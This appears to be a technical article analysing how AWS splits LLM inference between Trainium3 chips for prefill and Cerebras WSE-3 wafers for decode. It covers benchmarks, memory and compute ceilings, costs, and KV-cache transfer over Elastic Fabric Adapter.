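Trainium3's lead thus comes almost entirely from its price. The 4% in EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) seems to be the best result per chip. Even so, matching the GB300's per-chip performance is impressive with half the HBM and about 60% of the bandwidth.

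Trainium3 did worse on the time to first token, which matters most for its role in the split service. EconoTimes reports that at peak performance the slowest 10% of requests waited at least 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and 1.8 on the GB300. Chen and colleagues say this wait needs to improve. Quilici and colleagues consider anything from 0.2 to 5 seconds normal for agents, so 4.5 is acceptable but close to the limit. The GB300's sixfold advantage in 4-bit calculation may explain part of the gap. But the wait includes time in the queue as well as prefill, so a Trainium3 that no longer had to generate answers might do better.

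According to Faisal, Amazon submitted the Trainium3 benchmark results itself, and SemiAnalysis called them a preview that could still change. AWS engineers also helped validate SemiAnalysis's separate tests of the chip's components. The dollar figures are based on SemiAnalysis's own estimates of what the hardware costs to own, not on AWS's prices. By Nvidia's figures, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

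It isn't entirely clear which server AWS used either. Faisal says the tested UltraServer holds up to 144 chips, but Chen and colleagues call it "Trainium 3 PDS", a name Patel and colleagues use for the air-cooled version with 64 chips.

AgentX covers both stages, so it also shows how Trainium3 performs without Cerebras. Trainium3 gave users about 350 tokens per second on a very large model, although a system serves fewer users at that speed, so customers satisfied with a few hundred tokens per second don't need the WSE-3.

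### Why AWS uses its own chip

Trainium3 is cheap, but its greatest advantage over Nvidia is outside prefill. These figures are each chip's peak specifications divided by its hourly cost from SemiAnalysis.

| Per dollar of hourly cost | Trainium3 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculation (petaflops) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4-bit calculation (petaflops) | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 137 | 125 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.7 | 3.5 |

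Trainium3's biggest advantage is its bandwidth, which prefill hardly uses. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 reaches its full bandwidth with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. For prefill at 8 bits, Trainium3 is only about 11% better value than the GB300 on paper, and at 4 bits it is much worse value.

The case for Trainium3 is stronger when the alternative is running everything on the WSE-3. Matching the wafer's dense compute rate takes about six Trainium3 chips, which cost AWS roughly $6.50 an hour by SemiAnalysis's estimate. A CS-3 would have to cost less than that to be better value for prefill, which is unlikely for a system built around an entire wafer. Trainium3 also has plenty of HBM for finished caches awaiting transfer and for prompt openings that may be reused.

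AWS also has more control over the supply. Patel and colleagues describe how AWS buys components from several vendors, pushes its suppliers hard on price and accepts whatever design gets the chips into service soonest at the lowest cost. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic already serves its models on both Trainium2 and Trainium3. AWS may not have the supply to itself for long, though. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027. It also describes Trainium3SR, a new SRAM-based chip that Amazon designed for decode.

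### Software for separating the stages

The Trainium-only version of the split is older than the deal with Cerebras. AWS (2025) added it to Neuron, its software for Trainium, in mid-2025, along with prefix caching. At first the split worked with only one prefill server and one decode server. In July 2026, AWS (2026) released a beta that supports several servers of each kind on Trainium2 and Trainium3. For the beta, AWS listed Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, and two open-weight models from OpenAI.

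The newer software can divide the model differently for each stage. AWS's example splits prefill four ways and decode eight ways, and the software matches the attention heads between the two stages when it moves the cache. The service with Cerebras needs something similar, since the model isn't divided on a wafer the way it is across a group of Trainium chips.

AWS suggests in its original guide that an operator can double the number of prefill servers if prompts become twice as long. This works for short prompts, where the weights account for most of the calculations, but going from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens in the example would take about two and a half times as many servers.

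## Generating the answer on the WSE-3

The equipment that prints chips can expose at most 858 square millimeters of silicon at a time. A GPU die can't be larger than that, so companies build bigger GPUs by joining several dies. Cerebras prints the same die 84 times on one wafer, in a 12-by-7 grid, and leaves the dies uncut. Wires across the gaps join them into a single processor of 46,225 square millimeters, a square about 21.5 cm wide.

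Every wafer has some defects. Xie, Nanos and Kan explain that the WSE-3 has 970,000 very small cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. A defect therefore removes little computing capacity, and extra wiring routes data around it.

Each core has about 49 kilobytes of SRAM next to its calculating circuits. SRAM takes up half of the silicon and adds up to 44 GB, slightly more than a single HBM stack holds on a Blackwell Ultra GPU, which has eight. A core can read all of its own memory in about 2 microseconds. The cores share no memory, so each must receive any other data it needs over a network that connects neighboring cores.

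### Two bandwidth figures

Cerebras gives the WSE-3's memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, but SiliconANGLE reported 27 petabytes per second of "internal memory bandwidth" when AWS and Cerebras announced their deal. The higher figure is almost certainly the bandwidth of the network between the cores.

The evidence comes from the CS-4, a newer system that Cerebras (2026) introduced in August 2026. It is a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo processors, which use the same wafer as the WSE-3 and have the same 44 GB of memory, but run at twice the clock speed. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect the CS-4 to generate tokens about twice as fast as the CS-3.

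StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* lists the rack's memory bandwidth as 129.6 petabytes per second and its on-chip network bandwidth as 160.5. The rack has three wafers running at twice the clock speed of the original WSE-3, so dividing by six gives 21.6 and 26.8 petabytes per second for the original. SiliconANGLE also compared the 27 petabytes per second with NVLink, the network between Nvidia's GPUs. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for the on-chip network.

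The Turbo can also be confused with the WSE-3. Talpade credits Cerebras's chip with 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of one GB300 GPU, which matches the Turbo. The WSE-3 in the AWS announcement has about 2,600 times the GPU's bandwidth.

Part of this lead comes from the wafer's size. The WSE-3 has about 56 times the area of a GPU with one large die, such as Nvidia's older A100, and roughly 28 times that of a Blackwell Ultra, which has two dies. Per unit area, the WSE-3 still has more than 90 times the Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth.

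Xie, Nanos and Kan make a comparison based on price, matching one wafer with 16 Nvidia GPUs, or about $1 million worth of hardware. The wafer has over 160 times the bandwidth of 16 Blackwell Ultras but only about one hundredth of their memory.

### A token's path through four wafers

With 16-bit weights, the 70-billion-weight example takes up 140 GB and needs four wafers. Cerebras also split Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same shape, across four wafers, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Enters AI Inference Blows Away Tiny NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (2024), a report on a Cerebras conference talk. The first wafer holds layers 1 to 20, the second holds layers 21 to 40, and so on. Each layer has its own region of about 45,000 cores, which store its weights and its part of every user's KV cache. The next layer is in the region beside it.

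Once the cache has arrived from Trainium3, each new token takes the following path:

1. The first region receives the 8,192 numbers that represent the latest token. Each core multiplies its small block of weights by the matching part of that list.
2. No core has a complete result, so the cores pass partial sums to their neighbors and add them up.
3. The region now has the token's query, key and value. It adds the key and value to the cache and computes attention.
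4. After the layer's remaining multiplications, the region sends 8,192 new numbers to the next layer's region, which repeats the process.
5. After layer 20, the numbers leave the first wafer over Ethernet and enter the second. At 16 bits they amount to only 16 kilobytes.
6. After layer 80, the fourth wafer produces the probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, and the first wafer starts again.

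The weights never move. Engineers call this arrangement pipeline parallelism, and Xie, Nanos and Kan argue that Cerebras has no real alternative. A CS-3 can send or receive only 150 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange over NVLink. Faster connections would take up space on every die because all 84 must be identical, including those in the middle of the wafer, where the connections couldn't reach the edge.

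The delay matters even more than the bandwidth. Sending 16 kilobytes takes a tenth of a microsecond at full speed, but Xie, Shan and Chu put the delay between two CS-3 wafers at 5 microseconds. Four transfers per token, including the return to the first wafer, add 20 microseconds. If Cerebras split every layer over all four wafers instead, the wafers would have to exchange results about 160 times per token. The delays alone would add 800 microseconds per token and limit generation to 1,250 tokens per second.

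Cerebras likewise puts all the experts of a mixture-of-experts layer on one wafer, so tokens travel to their experts over the wafer's fast internal network.

### What limits the speed

At full bandwidth, a wafer would read the example's 140 GB of weights in 6.7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens per second. Published speeds are in the low thousands. Much of the gap arises because a user's token is in only one layer at a time, and that layer occupies only a twentieth of a wafer's cores.

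The table gives the ceilings for one user in the example, with 16-bit weights and caches. The calculation uses the WSE-3's dense rate of 15.6 petaflops and assumes the cores lose no time communicating.

| What sets the ceiling | Short text (tokens/s) | After 32,000 tokens (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth of a whole wafer | 150,000 | 140,000 |
| Calculation rate of a whole wafer | 111,000 | 70,000 |
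| Bandwidth of one layer's region | 7,500 | 7,000 |
| Calculation rate of one layer's region | 5,600 | 3,500 |
| Same, plus delays between wafers | 5,000 | 3,300 |

Compute limits generation on the WSE-3 more than memory bandwidth does, which is consistent with the wafer's unusually low threshold for arithmetic intensity. A long text slows the answer because attention requires more computation.

He, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *WaferLLM* that the cores also lose time communicating. They wrote their own inference software for the previous wafer, the WSE-2, which has 850,000 cores and 40 GB of memory. The software generated 2,700 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. Reading that model's 16 GB of weights at the WSE-2's full 22 petabytes per second would allow almost 1.4 million tokens per second. Qwen2-72B, which is close in size to the example, didn't fit on their single wafer,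 so they ran some of its layers and scaled up the result to estimate 840 tokens per second.

Their tests of single multiplications help explain the loss. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of about 268 million weights took 1.2 microseconds, which works out to 2% of the wafer's bandwidth. A matrix four times as large took only 1.7 times as long and used about 5%. Much of the time must therefore be overhead that doesn't depend on the amount of data. The largest matrices inside the layers of Llama 3 70B have about 235 million weights each, close to the smaller test matrix, which used less of the bandwidth. He and colleagues name three causes: the cores can't fully overlap reading with calculating, those at the edge have too little to do, and messages take time to cross the wafer.

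Better software can reduce the time cores take to add up their results. By default, Cerebras passed a running total from core to core along a row, so a row of 420 cores needed about 420 steps. WaferLLM adds up small groups first and then combines their totals, which takes roughly 40 steps. This made the multiplication up to 4.6 times as fast.

Adding cores doesn't solve the problem. When He and colleagues went from 176,400 to 435,600 cores for Llama 3 8B, generation slowed from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second because messages had farther to travel. Prefill on the same wafer got faster with more cores because it has enough computation to use them.

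He et al. also blame the small memory of each core. It forces the software to spread the model's layers over separate regions of the chip, most of which sit idle while one works. They estimate that this reduces chip utilization fivefold, and that cores with more memory and computing power might allow over 10,000 tokens per second.

Cerebras's software is different and the WSE-3 is newer, so these percentages don't carry over exactly. But The Next Platform reported that Cerebras's inference became 3.5 times as fast between August and October 2024, which it attributed to software catching up with the hardware, so memory bandwidth can't have been the main limit before then. The website TensorFeed lists Cerebras's speed on Llama 3.1 70B as roughly 2,100 tokens per second, which is 42% of the last ceiling in the table for short texts.

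### Room for three users

Four wafers have 176 GB of memory, and the model's weights leave 36 GB of it for KV caches. The cache for the example's prompt takes 10.5 GB at 16 bits, so only three users with prompts that long fit at once.

This limits the number of customers and also wastes the processor. Since each token occupies one layer at a time, 80 layers could serve 80 users at once without slowing any of them. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model nearly 7 times* (2026), James Wang, Cerebras's director of product marketing, compared the users to people queuing for bagels. With three users, at least 77 of the 80 regions are idle at any moment.

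The next table shows how many caches of the 32,000-token prompt would fit with other choices. The numbers are upper limits because programs and intermediate results also take up some of the memory.

| Weights | Caches | Wafers | Free memory (GB) | Cache per user (GB) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 4 | 36 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 4 | 106 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 4 | 106 | 5.2 | 20 |
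| 4-bit | 8-bit | 4 | 141 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 2 | 18 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 8 | 212 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit, compressed as in DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 106 | 1.15 | 92 |

Lower precision makes room for more users but doesn't necessarily speed up their answers. The WSE-3 calculates no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Cerebras (2026) stores the weights of the large model Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits but still calculates at 16 bits. An operator could use the saved memory to run the model on two wafers instead of four, but each layer would then have half as many cores, which would halve its maximum calculation speed.

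Doubling the number of wafers to eight allows almost seven times as many users, since all the added memory can hold caches. The extra transfers add 20 microseconds per token, which is about 4% of the time per token at 2,000 tokens per second.

Newer attention designs help most. The last row uses StepFun's figure for DeepSeek-V3's cache, though a real model would need new training to adopt that design. With 92 users, every layer would have work. Xie, Nanos and Kan conclude that such compression might make Cerebras attractive even for models with over a trillion weights, if enough people use them at once.

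But prompts are getting longer. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, Xie, Nanos and Kan found that almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026. At the AgentX benchmark's median of 142,000 tokens, the example's 16-bit cache would grow to 46.5 GB, so four wafers couldn't serve even one user.

Each CS-3 also comes with a server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing caches. This memory is useful between requests but too slow for decode. With all four wafers loading their own part of the example's cache at 150 gigabytes per second, fetching it for every token would take 17 milliseconds and limit the user to 57 tokens per second.

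The software also determines which of the wafer's cores store the cache. If it adds every new key and value at the end, one row of cores fills up while others still have space. In tests by He and colleagues, this stopped Llama 3 8B after 382 tokens. Their software moves older entries to neighboring rows as new ones arrive, which made room for 137,548 tokens.

Cerebras can't expect smaller transistors to let it fit much more memory on the chip. TSMC made the WSE-3 with a newer process than the WSE-2, but the WSE-3 has only 10% more SRAM, and SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, a denser type of memory, on the wafer in its CS-6.

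### Measured speeds in 2026

Many providers now use speculative decoding to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those it accepts. On the wafer, the drafted tokens can follow each other through the layers and use regions that would otherwise be idle. The number of tokens generated per second can then exceed the large model's passes per second, so the ceilings calculated above don't apply directly.

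The best independent measurements come from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In April 2026 its *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed Cerebras at 1,652 tokens per second for OpenAI's open-weight model, with the next-fastest provider at 681. For Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, the company measured Cerebras at 981 tokens per second on 6 May, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service. That test used a private endpoint that Cerebras provided, and Cerebras confirmed that speculative decoding contributed to the speed.

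The speeds available for two OpenAI models are vendor figures. OpenAI promised over 1,000 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, and Cerebras later reported 1,200. In August, OpenAI announced up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the speed of its standard service (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Only selected customers had access to Ultrafast mode.

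| Model | Tokens per second | Date (2026) | Source of the figure | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 1,652 | April | Artificial Analysis | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 6 May | Artificial Analysis | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | March | Cerebras | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | August | OpenAI | Unknown |

None of these models matches the dense 70-billion-weight example. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, yet it runs more slowly than Llama 3.1 70B does in TensorFeed's figure. This may be partly because it runs on about 20 CS-3 systems. The delays between 20 wafers add 100 microseconds to each pass, and the cores also have to send tokens to different experts in every layer.

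Faster generation doesn't shorten a whole task by the same factor, because agents also wait for prefill and for tools to finish. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras ran a benchmark of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast in Ultrafast mode as with standard GPT-5.6 Sol, well below the 14-fold speedup in generation.

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put the average time per task at 0.9 minutes on Cerebras and 11.2 minutes on Amazon Bedrock's existing service. This twelvefold difference is consistent with David Brown's promise of inference "an order of magnitude faster", at least for this model. Cerebras's service was somewhat less accurate, scoring 92% of the reference version's result, while Bedrock's scored 104%.

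### Power and cost

Estimates of power draw range from 23 kilowatts for a CS-3 (Xie, Shan and Chu) to about 27 kilowatts for the WSE-3 (ServeTheHome). At 25 kilowatts each, the example's four wafers draw 100 kilowatts. If each user receives 2,000 tokens per second, the system uses about 17 joules per token with three users and 2.5 with 20. Its energy efficiency therefore depends heavily on how many caches fit.

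According to Xie, Nanos and Kan, cooling water has to reach the wafer at about 21°C, while Nvidia's NVL72 racks accept water at up to 45°C. A data center with CS-3 systems therefore needs more chillers.

He and colleagues compared the WSE-2's energy use with that of an A100 GPU made with the same generation of chip technology. The GPU used 10 to 22 times as much energy as the wafer for the multiplications that dominate decode, but less than a third as much for those that dominate prefill. Over whole requests, the wafer was 1.4 to 1.7 times as energy-efficient as the GPU. These results favor using the wafer only for decode, although both chips are now old.

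The main objection to Cerebras is cost. Xie, Nanos and Kan estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000. The wafer accounts for about $20,000 of that, and much of the rest goes to custom power delivery and cooling. Four systems would cost $1.8 million, or $600,000 for each of the three users that the example can serve at 16 bits. With 20 users, the cost per user falls to $90,000.

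GPUs can spread their cost over far more users than Cerebras systems can. Xie, Nanos and Kan calculate that 24 CS-3 systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks, which together have nearly 100 times as much memory. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* found that one B200 could serve almost 900 users at 50 tokens per second each, or 44,489 tokens per second in total, at 1.1 cents per million tokens. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that serving 256 long requests at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, would take about 40 Cerebras systems, costing over $20 million.

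Cerebras replies that customers don't pay many times more for its speed. Wang told VentureBeat that the company's prices were in the "middle-upper range of GPU pricing", and that it didn't want to compete with cheap services running at 20 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis's figures only partly support this. Cerebras was the most expensive of 15 providers of gpt-oss-120b, at $0.76 per task, while the cheapest cost $0.07. But Cerebras cost only about twice as much as Bedrock, which cost $0.35 and took 12 times as long.

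To improve efficiency, Cerebras takes prefill off the wafer. Talpade says this produced five times as many tokens per megawatt in Cerebras's own cloud.

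## Moving the cache from Trainium3 to the WSE-3 over Elastic Fabric Adapter

When Trainium3 handles prefill, the KV cache has to cross a network before the WSE-3 can start writing the answer. The example's 32,000-token prompt produces 10.5 GB of cache. The WSE-3 can write the whole 1,000-token answer in about half a second, so even a short wait for that data is noticeable.

### How EFA carries the data

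A program that sends data over a network normally hands it to the operating system, which copies it, cuts it into packets and passes them to the network card. EFA skips the operating system. According to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*, programs give instructions directly to the EFA device through a software library called Libfabric. EFA also supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor.

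It isn't clear whether EFA can reach a Trainium3 chip's own memory this way. AWS lists the feature for Trainium2 servers but not for the Trainium3 server. However, AWS's software for splitting inference supports Trainium3, and its developer guide describes transfers straight from chip to chip, so the list may be out of date. If the list is right, the cache has to pass through the server's ordinary memory, which adds a copy.

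The packets travel over AWS's own protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD). A large data center has many paths between any two servers. With TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable transfers, the switches keep each connection on one path so that its packets stay in order. Two heavy connections can then end up on the same path while other paths are nearly empty. SRD spreads the packets of even a single transfer over many paths, as *A Cloud-Optimized Transport Protocol for Elastic and Scalable HPC* (Shalev, Ayoub et al., 2020) explains. The sender measures the round-trip time on each path and avoids the slow ones. If a path fails, the sender resends the lost packets along another. It doesn't wait for the whole network to update its routes, because that update takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as resending.

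Because SRD sends packets over many paths, they arrive out of order, and SRD leaves the sorting to the software above it. This is mostly harmless for a KV cache because every piece has a fixed place in memory. But the sender can't signal that it has finished by writing a flag after the cache, since the flag might arrive first. In *A Practitioner Guide to AWS EFA Programming*, Zhou and Xu (2026) count ordering among the main difficulties, and their software restores the order at the receiver.

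Shalev and colleagues tested SRD with 48 simultaneous transfers from four servers to a single one. A group of Trainium3 chips sending to one CS-3 would create similar congestion. SRD finished in close to the shortest possible time, while the slowest TCP transfers took 3 to 20 times that minimum. But the receiving link ran at 100 gigabits per second, a twelfth of what a CS-3 can receive.

EFA traffic can't leave an Availability Zone, AWS's term for a data center or a cluster of them with independent power. AWS therefore has to install the CS-3 systems in the same zone as the Trainium3 servers that feed them, and it can't use spare Trainium3 chips in another zone for this purpose.

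### How long the transfer takes

At 16 bits per value, the example's cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for 128,000 tokens. Slides shown at the IETF, the internet's standards body, give 40 GB for Llama 3 70B, which has the same shape.

In an UltraServer, each Trainium3 chip has 200 gigabits per second of EFA bandwidth, so a server with sixteen chips can send 3,200 gigabits per second and one with four chips can send 800. Cerebras' *CS-3 System* gives the CS-3's network rate as 1,200 gigabits per second, which PSC's *System Specifications* lists as twelve 100-gigabit Ethernet ports. Sixteen Trainium3 chips can therefore send data more than twice as fast as one CS-3 can receive it, but the example needs four CS-3 systems, which can together receive 4,800 gigabits per second.

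The table shows how long the example's 84-gigabit cache takes to send at full speed. The last column applies if Trainium3 sends each layer's cache as soon as it is ready and prefill takes 0.29 seconds on sixteen chips.

| Slowest part of the link | Gigabits per second | Sending the whole cache after prefill | Wait after prefill if sent layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CS-3 port | 100 | 0.84 s | 0.55 s |
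| One Trainium3 chip's share | 200 | 0.42 s | 0.13 s |
| Two chips' share | 400 | 0.21 s | 0.003 s |
| Four chips' share | 800 | 0.10 s | 0.001 s |
| One CS-3 | 1,200 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Sixteen chips' share | 3,200 | 0.03 s | 0.0003 s |

At 2,000 tokens per second, the WSE-3 generates the 1,000-token answer in 0.5 seconds, so a 0.21-second transfer adds 42% to that time. A GPU that generates 100 tokens per second for each user takes 10 seconds, and the same transfer adds 2%. A network that is fast enough for splitting inference between GPUs can therefore be too slow for the WSE-3.

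The link also has to carry the caches for all users combined. With 16-bit weights and caches, the four wafers have room for three users at a time. If each answer takes half a second, the wafers need six new caches per second, or about 500 gigabits per second. With 8-bit weights and caches, they have room for 20 users, which would require about 1,700 gigabits per second. The CS-3 systems can receive data that fast, but a single 400-gigabit link would leave them partly idle in both cases.

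Real transfers don't reach the full speed of the link. The IETF slides report tests of Mooncake, software from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that moves and stores KV caches. Mooncake reached 87 gigabytes per second over four 200-gigabit connections, or 87% of the maximum, but only 190 gigabytes per second over eight 400-gigabit connections, or 48%. These tests used a different protocol from EFA's. If the AWS link also reached only 48% of its maximum, the times in the third column would roughly double.

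### Sending each layer as soon as it is ready

Trainium3 can start sending the cache before it has finished computing it. Later layers don't change the first layer's keys and values, so the chips can send those while they work on the second layer. Luu's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* recommends this as the first step towards moving a cache without delaying decode, and notes that Mooncake calls it "Layer-wise Prefill".

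In the example, each layer takes about 3.6 milliseconds to compute and leaves 131 MB of cache. At 400 gigabits per second, sending one layer takes 2.6 milliseconds, so the network is done with it before the next is ready. After prefill, only the last layer remains to be sent. If *t* is the time to send a layer and *c* the time to compute it, the wait after prefill is

*t* if *t* ≤ *c*, and otherwise *t* + 79 × (*t* − *c*).

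At 200 gigabits per second, *t* is 5.2 milliseconds. The network falls 1.6 milliseconds further behind with every layer, for a total wait of 0.13 seconds. The link needs about 290 gigabits per second to keep pace.

The transfer is easier to hide behind prefill when the prompt is longer. The cache grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but prefill time grows faster because of attention, so a 128,000-token prompt needs only about 170 gigabits per second. The transfer is much harder to hide when Trainium3 has already cached most of the prompt. If 97% of the example's prompt is in Trainium3's cache, prefill takes only about 0.01 seconds, but the wafers still need all 10.5 GB unless they have kept a copy.

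Sending layer by layer also ties up memory on the receiving side. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, complains that common transfer software makes the decode machine reserve memory before prefill begins. This wastes scarce space on a wafer with room for only three users. Each place would be reserved for 0.29 seconds of prefill and then used for 0.5 seconds of decode, so it would sit idle 37% of the time. If the wafers instead fetched the cache at 3,200 gigabits per second after prefill finished, the idle share would fall to 5%, and the user would wait only a few hundredths of a second longer. With a fast link, it is probably better to start sending shortly before prefill ends.

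According to the developer guide for AWS's Trainium-only software, the decode server requests the cache only after prefill has finished and a place in the decode batch is free. The server continues decoding for other users while the cache arrives.

Layer-by-layer transfer can't remove every delay. If the wafers are full, a finished cache has to wait on Trainium3 or in the memory servers attached to the CS-3 systems. The machines also have to set up the transfer with a few messages, confirm that every piece has arrived, and possibly convert the data. Then the WSE-3 needs about half a millisecond for its first pass through the model.

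### What the two chips have to agree on

Two groups of Trainium chips can exchange a cache fairly easily because the same software writes and reads it. Trainium3 and the WSE-3 have unrelated designs, so a transfer between them works only if both interpret the cache's bytes the same way.

**Number format.** AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* lists four formats for Trainium3, including BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range, and MXFP8, in which groups of 8-bit numbers share a scale. Lockwood lists BF16, another 16-bit format and 8-bit integers for the WSE-3's cores. Both chips support BF16, so it is the obvious choice for the cache. An 8-bit cache would halve every transfer time and leave room for more users, but one side would probably have to convert it. Cerebras does work with smaller caches; Chieng (2026) assumes 8 bits in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*,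 a worked example with the three-trillion-weight model Kimi K3.

GPU software such as SGLang stores a cache in fixed-size pages, while on the wafers each layer's 131 MB has to be spread across about 45,000 cores, or roughly 3 KB per core. The software on both sides also has to use the same order for the numbers within each transferred key and value. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If Trainium3 sends rotated keys and the WSE-3 rotates them again, the answer will be nonsense, even if every byte arrives intact.

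Sixteen Trainium3 chips split every layer by attention heads, while the four wafers hold 20 whole layers each, so every chip must send part of the cache to every wafer. This takes 64 streams of about 164 MB each, if the two chips that share a key-value head also split the work of sending it. Where both chips store the same keys and values, the software must send only one copy.

Newer models complicate the division further. Kimi K3 has 24 layers with an ordinary KV cache and 69 that keep only a small, fixed-size state for each request. Chieng places the model on 59 wafers, each holding either one of the 24 layers or up to two of the 69. Trainium3 would have to send each wafer the right kind of data.

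The WSE-3 compares its queries with keys that Trainium3 computed, so both need the same version of the model. Small differences usually do little harm, such as Trainium3 rounding the weights to 8 bits while the WSE-3 uses 16. But the weights can't come from different training runs, because the queries from one weren't trained to match the keys from the other. When AWS updates a model, it has to switch both sides at once or pair old prefill servers only with old decode servers.

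The software around the chips has to match too. The serving program vLLM recognizes a piece of cache by a short code, which it computes from the cache's contents and a random seed. The instructions in AMD's *KV-Cache Offload* set the same seed on both machines so that the codes match. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, from the network and cloud company Cloudflare, reports that different inference servers need different information before they can start a transfer. Cloudflare had its request router supply that information.

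### KV Portal and the gaps in the AWS design

Cerebras addresses these problems with KV Portal, the program that moves the cache to the WSE-3 by RDMA. It also carries any other state that decode needs, according to Talpade, which would cover models like Kimi K3. Cerebras offers KV Portal either in a complete system, which includes the request router and the prefill software, or in a decode-only kit, which contains KV Portal and the decode engine and leaves the partner to supply the rest. The kit also includes a sample connection to open-source software and a simulated decode machine, which lets engineers test their side of the transfer without a wafer.

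The decode-only kit looks like the better fit for AWS, which has its own router and prefill software for Trainium. Talpade doesn't specify which package AWS has access to.

AWS and Cerebras haven't published how a CS-3 connects to EFA, or at what speed, and AWS's list of server types that support EFA doesn't include a Cerebras system. SRD runs on AWS's Nitro cards, whereas a programmable chip in the CS-3 converts the wafer's signals to standard Ethernet, as Xie and colleagues describe. Servers with EFA could receive the cache and pass it on to the CS-3 over Ethernet, which would add a step and possibly a bottleneck. Or AWS could fit EFA cards to the Cerebras system. Xie and colleagues suspect that Cerebras had this in mind when it gave the newer CS-4 a replaceable network module.

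KV Portal probably needs adapting as well. In the design that Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December 2026, it runs on the Nvidia GPUs and uses RDMA over Ethernet, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026). StorageReview reports that the CS-4 connects to other companies' chips through RoCE v2, the usual standard for RDMA over Ethernet. AWS considered RoCE for its data centers but rejected it because, as Shalev and colleagues explain, it relies on switches sending each other pause signals, which spread congestion through a large network and occasionally lock it up. Cerebras and AWS therefore have to make KV Portal work with EFA or translate between RoCE and EFA.

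The companies also haven't disclosed the cache's number format, whether Trainium3 sends the cache layer by layer, or what happens to it after the answer is finished. The last detail matters most in a long conversation.

### The second turn of a conversation

After the WSE-3 generates its 1,000 tokens, it holds the cache for 33,000 tokens, but Trainium3 has processed only the first 32,000. If the user replies with 500 more tokens, Trainium3 needs the keys and values for all 33,000 earlier tokens to run prefill on the reply, including those for the 1,000 it has not processed.

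Trainium3 can recompute the answer's part of the cache, or the Cerebras side can send it back. That part is 0.33 GB, and returning it during decode takes only about 5 gigabits per second per user. Both sides can also keep their caches between turns, so only the new part crosses the network. Finally, the WSE-3 can process the reply itself, since a CS-3 can run both stages.

The next table gives the delay before the second answer for sixteen Trainium3 chips running at half their peak rate and a link of 400 gigabits per second. It assumes that each transfer starts after prefill and leaves out fixed delays.

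| What happens | Prefill | Sent to the wafers | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side kept anything | 33,500 tokens, 0.31 s | 11.0 GB, 0.22 s | 0.53 s |
| Trainium3 kept the first prompt and recomputes the answer | 1,500 tokens, 0.02 s | 11.0 GB, 0.22 s | 0.24 s |
| Same, but the wafers also kept their cache | 1,500 tokens, 0.02 s | 0.5 GB or less, 0.01 s | 0.03 s |
| The WSE-3 returned the answer's cache, and both sides kept theirs | 500 tokens, 0.006 s | 0.16 GB, 0.003 s | 0.01 s |
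| The WSE-3 kept its cache and processes the reply itself | 500 tokens, about 0.004 s | nothing | about 0.004 s |

Most of the delay comes from resending cache that the wafers recently held, so it is more important for the Cerebras side to keep its copy than to send anything back.

The WSE-3 figure in the last row assumes that the 500 tokens follow one another through the layers, using some of the many regions that would otherwise be idle with so few users on the wafers. Processing these tokens on the WSE-3 fits Modular's advice to run short or mostly cached prompts on the decode machine, but it would depart from the announced division of labor, in which Cerebras said the WSE-3 "exclusively performs decode".

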